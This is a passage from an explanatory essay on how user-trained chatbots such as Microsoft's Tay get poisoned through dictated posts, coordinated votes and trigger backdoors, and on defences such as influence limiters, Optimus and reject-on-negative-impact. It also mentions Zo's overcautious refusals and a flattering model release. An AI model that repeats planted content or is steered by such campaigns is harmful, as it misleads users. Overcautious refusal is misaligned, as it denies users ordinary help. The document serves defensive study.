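A large number of messages offers less protection against manipulation than it seems to, because most people never rate anything. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 replies, about 100 million replies to ordinary users would produce 100,000 hearts. A user who gave hearts to 200 replies would account for 0.0002 per cent of the replies but 0.2 per cent of the hearts, and a much larger share of the hearts on a rare topic.

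Careless ratings do little to counter a coordinated group, because they tend to cancel each other out. If 10,000 people voted at random on answers about one company, the totals for and against would typically differ by about 100, so 200 coordinated votes would outweigh them. Informed users who disagree with the group protect the system much better, because each of their votes offsets one of the group's.

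An agent can improve even when many of the comments it receives are misleading. In an experiment in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, a simulated user gave misleading comments on 80 per cent of tasks, and the agent's score still rose from 21.30 to 28.95. However, the numerical ratings remained truthful, and a version that didn't anchor its learning in user feedback reached 28.23, so the agent may have learned little from the comments.

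A reward model gives more protection against claims that a chatbot rarely makes. In the fourth step, Meta's chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score. If a chatbot states a particular falsehood once in 10,000 answers, the falsehood will appear among the four only about once in 2,500 prompts, so even a corrupted reward model would seldom reward it. If the chatbot writes insecure code in one answer out of five, at least one of the four will contain it 59 per cent of the time, so votes for insecure code could have an effect much sooner.

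Noise in the ratings can also make a hostile group harder to detect. Rando and Tramèr's reward models remained about as accurate on prompts without the trigger when 10 per cent of the data was hostile, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found their planted answers hard to tell from genuine ones. Real users sometimes praise answers that break a chatbot's rules, so a hostile vote for such an answer looks ordinary. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* would be easier to spot, because few people ask a chatbot hundreds of times to choose between a true statement and a false one. A group can avoid that risk by asking normal questions and voting on the answers, but then it can reinforce only what the chatbot already says without special prompting.

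## Safeguards, their costs and the developer's duty

Within days of Tay's withdrawal, people had suggested several fixes. Kristian Hammond listed them in MIT Technology Review: give the bot a list of banned terms, stop it learning from a single user, keep newly learned material out of its public tweets, or have a person moderate what it posts. A list of banned terms and a moderator both control what a bot posts, wherever the words came from. Limits on learning would not have stopped users from dictating posts, because Tay could repeat a sentence without learning it.

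The simplest fix for Tay was to remove "repeat after me". If Davi Ottenheimer was right that users dictated nearly all the abuse, this alone would have prevented most of it, and Tay would have lost only a novelty feature. Microsoft could even have kept the feature in private messages, where only the person who typed the words would have seen them repeated.

Some abuse would have remained, including the captions on pictures of Hitler and the answers about genocide and the Holocaust. More prepared replies, like the one on Eric Garner, might have prevented those answers. They would not have prevented the answer about Ricky Gervais, because the question was harmless, so Microsoft would also have needed to check what Tay wrote. Such caution can also block harmless conversation, as when Zo later refused to discuss the Qur'an with people who mentioned it innocently.

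Safeguards on learning would have mattered for Tay's next version if Microsoft had trained one on the logs, and they matter for any current system that trains on what its users type or rate.

### Limits on who contributes and how much

A developer can choose which users' messages to train on before anyone reads the messages. Training only on accounts more than a month old would exclude most people who join briefly to cause trouble and most newly made fake accounts, but not a supplement seller who creates accounts well in advance. It would also exclude sincere newcomers, who may have needs that the developer knows little about.

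Another option is to exclude people for bad conduct. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Offensive semantics Censorship System for Chatbots* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier chatbot, Safebot, that does this. It marks users who post offensive messages and stores what they wrote. If anyone later tries to teach it something close to a stored message, it refuses to learn it and warns the user. This works against familiar insults, even from new accounts, but not against new kinds of insult.

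Capping the number of messages the developer trains on from each account limits how much one person can steer the system. Suppose one account sends 1,000 messages on a topic that ten other people mention once each. Without a cap, that account supplies 99 per cent of the messages on the topic. With a cap of one message per account, its share falls to one in 11, or 9 per cent. Its owner would need 1,000 accounts to get back to 99 per cent.

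The cap makes a campaign more expensive but not impossible. If accounts cost a dollar each, the owner would have to spend about 1,000 dollars, which would deter most pranksters but perhaps not a company. A cap also doesn't stop 1,000 real people from sending one message each, which users of a popular message board could organize. And it discards most of what frequent users contribute, such as 50 corrections from one person on 50 different subjects. A separate cap for each topic would discard less.

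### The influence limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposes an adjustable cap on each person's influence over a recommender system, based on that person's record. Recommender systems already had a problem with bought ratings. For example, people could pay to have an article voted up on the news site Digg.

Their *influence limiter* keeps a running score for every rater. In a simplified version, suppose a site predicts that Ana will give a film three stars. Ben then gives it five, and the site raises its prediction for Ana to four. If Ana later gives the film five stars, Ben's rating has cut the site's error from two to one, so his score rises by one. If she gives it one star, his rating has increased the error from two to three, so his score falls by one. The site never lets Ben move a prediction by more stars than his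 score plus a small starting allowance.

The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate from them. If n is 1,000 and c is 10 stars, each newcomer starts with 0.01 stars. No rater can do more net damage than that, so 1,000 fake accounts can add at most 10 stars of error in total across every film they ever rate. Under mild technical assumptions, this guarantee holds however few of the raters are honest. The scheme also gives people no reason to lie about their tastes, because they gain the most influence by making the predictions accurate.

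This protection also limits honest newcomers. If Ben starts with a limit of 0.01 stars, the site almost ignores him at first, even if his advice is perfect. A useful rating can raise his limit by at most the amount the site let him move the prediction, so the limit can at most double each time. He needs at least seven useful ratings before he can move a prediction by a full star. To withstand 100,000 fake accounts, the site would start him at 0.0001 stars, and he would need at least 14.

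In general, the information the site loses from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c, which is why protection against 100 times as many fake accounts requires only seven more ratings from Ben. Resnick and Sami also proved that any system with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case. A well-informed newcomer looks just like someone guessing at random until both have rated many items, so a system that restrains the guesser must restrain the newcomer too. With no limit on the number of fake accounts, the system would have to ignore everybody.

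The guarantee covers net damage, not damage to any particular item. A film studio could rate many films helpfully and then use all its credit to promote a bad film of its own. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of each rating, so it doesn't cover ratings that mislead later predictions.

It would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because it depends on Ana eventually rating the film. Someone who gets a false answer about an obscure company may never find out, and the developer then has nothing to judge the contributors by.

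### Filtering for abuse

A content filter can catch abuse from any user, but it has to account for the conversation. Cai and colleagues cite the reply "He is a great man", which is harmless if the question was about Newton but not if it was about Osama bin Laden. Filters also miss some abuse, especially when attackers adapt, as Weeks and colleagues found.

Cheruvu and colleagues designed their 2026 defence, Optimus, on the assumption that its filter would be imperfect. It has three steps:

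1. A language model with safety training judges whether it would be safe to continue each conversation, and flags the ones that seem unsafe.
2. The system replaces the reply in each flagged conversation with a harmless one and trains the chatbot on the repaired data.
3. Preference training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the harmless replies than the abusive ones they replaced.

The third step is meant to teach the chatbot to avoid abuse in general, including kinds the filter missed. Cheruvu and colleagues tested Optimus on the small DD-BART model against attacks designed to evade filters. The table shows the percentage of the chatbot's replies that were toxic after retraining. The last column comes from a separate attack that used a trigger.

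| Defence | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76% | 54.78% | 62.18% |
| Earlier filter from Weeks and colleagues | 1.70% | 18.08% | 15.56% |
| Optimus | 0.02% | 0.64% | 0.04% |

The method also worked well on LLaMA-2-Chat, the larger model in the study. When the training data contained offensive examples, 28.2 per cent of the model's replies to toxic prompts were toxic with the best filter alone, compared with 1.2 per cent or less with the full method using the same filter.

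Optimus needs its filter to find some of the abuse. In one test, the researchers weakened the filter so that it found only 15 per cent of the examples in which a chatbot agreed with a toxic remark, which were the most common kind of harm in that dataset. The retrained model then gave harmful replies to 46 per cent of test prompts, compared with about 60 per cent without a defence. In another test, an attacker who knew the system in detail tricked it into writing some toxic replacement replies, and 17.3 per cent of the chatbot's replies were harmful.

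In one comparison, Optimus roughly doubled the training time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours, not counting the time to write the replacement replies. That increase would probably be manageable for a large developer. The bigger limitation is that Optimus screens only for toxic conversations, so it would miss a supplement seller's polite recommendations or a false claim about a company. It may also flag people who quote an insult to describe what happened to them, which could teach the chatbot to give them a stock reply.

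### Rejecting examples that make a model worse

A developer can also judge a training example by its effect on the model, without deciding whether the example is offensive. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this idea on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned from how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate email.

In the main attack, someone sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. After SpamBayes trains on them, it treats those words as signs of spam and starts to hide legitimate email. When the attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate messages, enough to make the program useless.

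Their defence, *reject on negative impact*, tests each new message before SpamBayes learns from it:

1. Choose 20 messages at random from an existing collection as a small training set, and another 50 as a test set.
2. Train one copy of the filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second copy makes on the test set.
4. Do this five times with different random choices, and reject the new message if the average harm is large.

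Each attack message caused the filter to misclassify, on average, at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 additional errors on average. A threshold between those figures caught all the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and attack messages that each contain a whole dictionary should be unusually easy to detect.

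The defence failed against a narrower attack. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam full of a rival's name and products, so that the customer's filter later hides the rival's bid. Since the bid hasn't arrived yet, nothing in the test set resembles it, and the hostile spam seems no more harmful than any other. A campaign to change a chatbot's answers about one obscure company would also escape detection unless the developer happened to test for that company.

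Checking examples one at a time can also miss those that do harm only in combination. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that uses correctly labelled examples. Each is very similar to ordinary data, but together they push a classifier towards one chosen mistake. The attack got past three defences, including one the researchers had adapted to detect attacks of this kind.

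Rejecting examples according to their effect on the model also takes a lot of computation, and *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) warns that it can be unreliable when the dataset is small. Nelson and colleagues' method needs at least five extra training runs for each new message. That is feasible for a program that counts words but not for a large language model with a million new messages. A developer could instead test all the messages from one account or one day together, which would take fewer training runs and might expose examples that are harmful only as a group.

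The method also needs a test set that the developer can trust. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) pointed out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a developer with plenty of it could train on that data alone. The paper called it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting good but unusual examples.

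### Delay, testing and staged release

Periodic retraining gives a developer time to review messages before training on them. The delay alone would have kept Tay from repeating one user's abuse to another on the same day, if Tay was learning from users at all. It also gives other people time to discuss the same topic, so that their messages dilute a campaign's. However, the chatbot can't pick up today's news or slang from its users, and a patient group can outlast any delay.

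Reading messages at random is a poor way to find a small campaign. If a group sends one in every 1,000 messages and reviewers read 1,000, they will see one of the group's on average, but they have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Reviewers would do better to sort the messages by topic first, because hundreds of similar remarks about one little-known company would stand out.

After training, the developer can test the new version on a fixed set of questions. This is a good way to catch gradual damage, which a developer can miss by comparing each version only with the last. If the developer accepts a drop of one point each time, the score could fall by 20 points over 20 releases without any release failing. But a test covers only what somebody thought to include. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 release had no specific measure of flattery, and few developers will have a question about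 every obscure company. Fixed answers also go out of date, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer based on newer information.

Releasing a new version to a few users first limits how many people it can harm. With 1 per cent of its traffic, Tay would have sent about one tweet a minute, few enough for one person to read. But a small trial can easily miss a problem. If users raise a topic once in 100,000 messages, a trial of 10,000 messages has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Trial users may also behave better than the public, as Meta found with BlenderBot 3.

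### Monitoring and rollback

A developer who monitors a system after release can cut an incident short, though usually only after someone notices the damage. At Tay's average rate, every ten minutes of delay meant about 1,000 more tweets. An automatic alarm for replies that copied a user's last message would probably have gone off soon after "repeat after me" became public, nearly four hours before Microsoft took the bot offline.

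Monitoring works best against obvious abuse. A slight bias in answers about a product might never set off an alarm, and if a developer noticed it months later, restoring an older copy of the model would also remove everything useful it had learned since. Nor would restoring it remove screenshots or memes from the web, as xAI found when Grok 4 searched for its own surname and picked up a meme.

Cai and colleagues propose training an affected chatbot out of its abusive replies instead of rolling it back. The chatbot writes several possible answers to each message, a second model scores how offensive they are, and reinforcement learning makes the offensive ones less likely. Nobody has to find the messages that did the damage. However, the training made the chatbot's ordinary replies somewhat worse, and it can correct only the faults that the second model detects.

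### Coordinated groups and sincere minorities

Sincere complaints and a coordinated hoax could look identical in a developer's logs. Suppose a chatbot uses a word that is harmless in English but a serious insult in a language with few speakers. After a community newsletter mentions this, 200 people open accounts in the same week to complain in much the same words. Another 200 people, on a message board, could agree to send similar messages pretending that some other harmless word is an insult, hoping to make the chatbot refuse to use it.

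Most of the safeguards would treat the two groups alike. A cap of one message per account would let both through. A rule against new accounts would exclude both, and an influence limiter would give both very little weight because neither has a record. Rejection by negative impact might exclude both if the trusted data used the two words freely.

Better detection is of limited help if most groups of this kind are sincere. If 10 of 1,000 sudden clusters of similar messages are hostile campaigns and the rest are sincere, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the campaigns but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sincere clusters will flag 9 campaigns and about 50 sincere groups. About 85 per cent of the groups it flags will have done nothing wrong.

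To tell the difference, the developer needs information from outside the data. In this case it could ask people who speak the language. It could also investigate who opened the accounts, but that would invade users' privacy, and it would find real people in both groups. Asking speakers of the language won't settle every disagreement. If 200 people want a chatbot to describe a disputed territory differently, the developer has to choose whose view counts.

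Hammond proposed that Tay name the source of newly learned "facts" when it used them in public, and tell users when it recognised that they were trying to manipulate it. Naming the source would let readers judge a claim without the developer having to decide who was sincere. Hammond also expected the shame of being exposed to stop even the nastiest attacks. That seems optimistic, since many of Tay's trolls posted anonymously and were proud of their screenshots.

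### Who was responsible for Tay

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected something like what happened to Tay. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Because its developers can't fully know how it will behave after release, the paper argues, it always has the kind of weakness that people exploited in Tay. Adapting a legal maxim, Miller and colleagues write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and they hold that developers take on an extra duty of care when they let such software learn from the public.

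They think this duty requires developers to control what the software first learns from, test it for longer than ordinary software, and admit what they don't know about it. They also think an independent board should review the project in advance, as universities do for experiments on people, and that the participants should be volunteers. They say Microsoft should have had people monitoring Tay for at least its first 24 hours, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. But monitoring would have kept all of those tweets from the public only if someone had approved every tweet before it appeared, which would have made Tay much slower.

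The best reply to this is in Peter Lee's post, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*. Lee promised to limit technical exploits but wrote that Microsoft "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". In effect, he argued that some kinds of misuse emerge only when the public uses a system.

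Lee had a point, because a crowd is much better at finding flaws than a few testers. If 300 people making ten attempts each had a 95 per cent chance of finding a rare flaw, three testers making ten attempts each would have only a 3 per cent chance. This justifies letting many people try to break a system, but they don't have to do it in public. Microsoft could have invited a few thousand volunteers to attack Tay in private. They might well have found "repeat after me", and the bot would not have insulted Zoë Quinn, who had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

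The evidence that users dictated posts to Tay also makes it a weaker example for Miller and colleagues. A command that posts any sentence a stranger types is a fault in a fixed program, and ordinary testing should find it. Their argument that developers have an extra duty still applies to systems like the retrained chatbots in the Virginia Tech experiment, where no single line of code was at fault.

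#### The users' share

Many people blamed the users. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay and found two main attitudes. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the worst of humanity, while others saw it as a threat and compared it to the killer machines of science fiction. Neither attitude has much to do with Microsoft's decisions, which critics such as Quinn and the designer Caroline Sinders focused on. Sinders said it was a design flaw if people could teach a bot to be racist, and pointed out that Twitter already had a long history of harassment.

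Newspapers tended to side with Microsoft. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) covers 56 stories from 13 online newspapers, chosen mainly for their readership in Spain. Forty per cent of the stories held Twitter users responsible, and 17 per cent held Microsoft responsible. A third described Tay as a person or a "baby robot" that users had harmed, while 12 per cent mentioned harm to women or to the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted.

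Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that everyone involved shares responsibility for what Tay did, but that only Microsoft is accountable, meaning it must explain what happened and prevent it from happening again. They argue that users should answer for their own messages but not for Tay's. This works well when a bot has learned from thousands of people, but less well when one user dictates its words. Someone who typed a slur after "repeat after me" chose every word of the tweet that followed, and is about as responsible for it as if they had posted it themselves.

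*Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) gives three reasons not to put most of the blame on the people a system learns from. It may be impossible to trace where the system learned something, thousands of people may each have contributed a little, and some may have taught it something bad by accident. These are good reasons when a system has learned from its users, but they don't apply to a tweet that a user dictated, because the thread shows who typed the words.

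But blaming the users more doesn't reduce Microsoft's responsibility. The people who dictated abuse to Tay did so on purpose, and Microsoft gave them an easy way to do it in public. Although Lee called the abuse a coordinated attack, he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it, in a line that Miller and colleagues quote.

Scherer had some sympathy for developers. Standards of politeness vary between cultures and situations, and a restriction that stops a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. Warning people not to send Tay racist tweets would hardly have deterred the trolls. But Scherer thought the law would probably give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption, because of the problems with blaming the people a system learns from.
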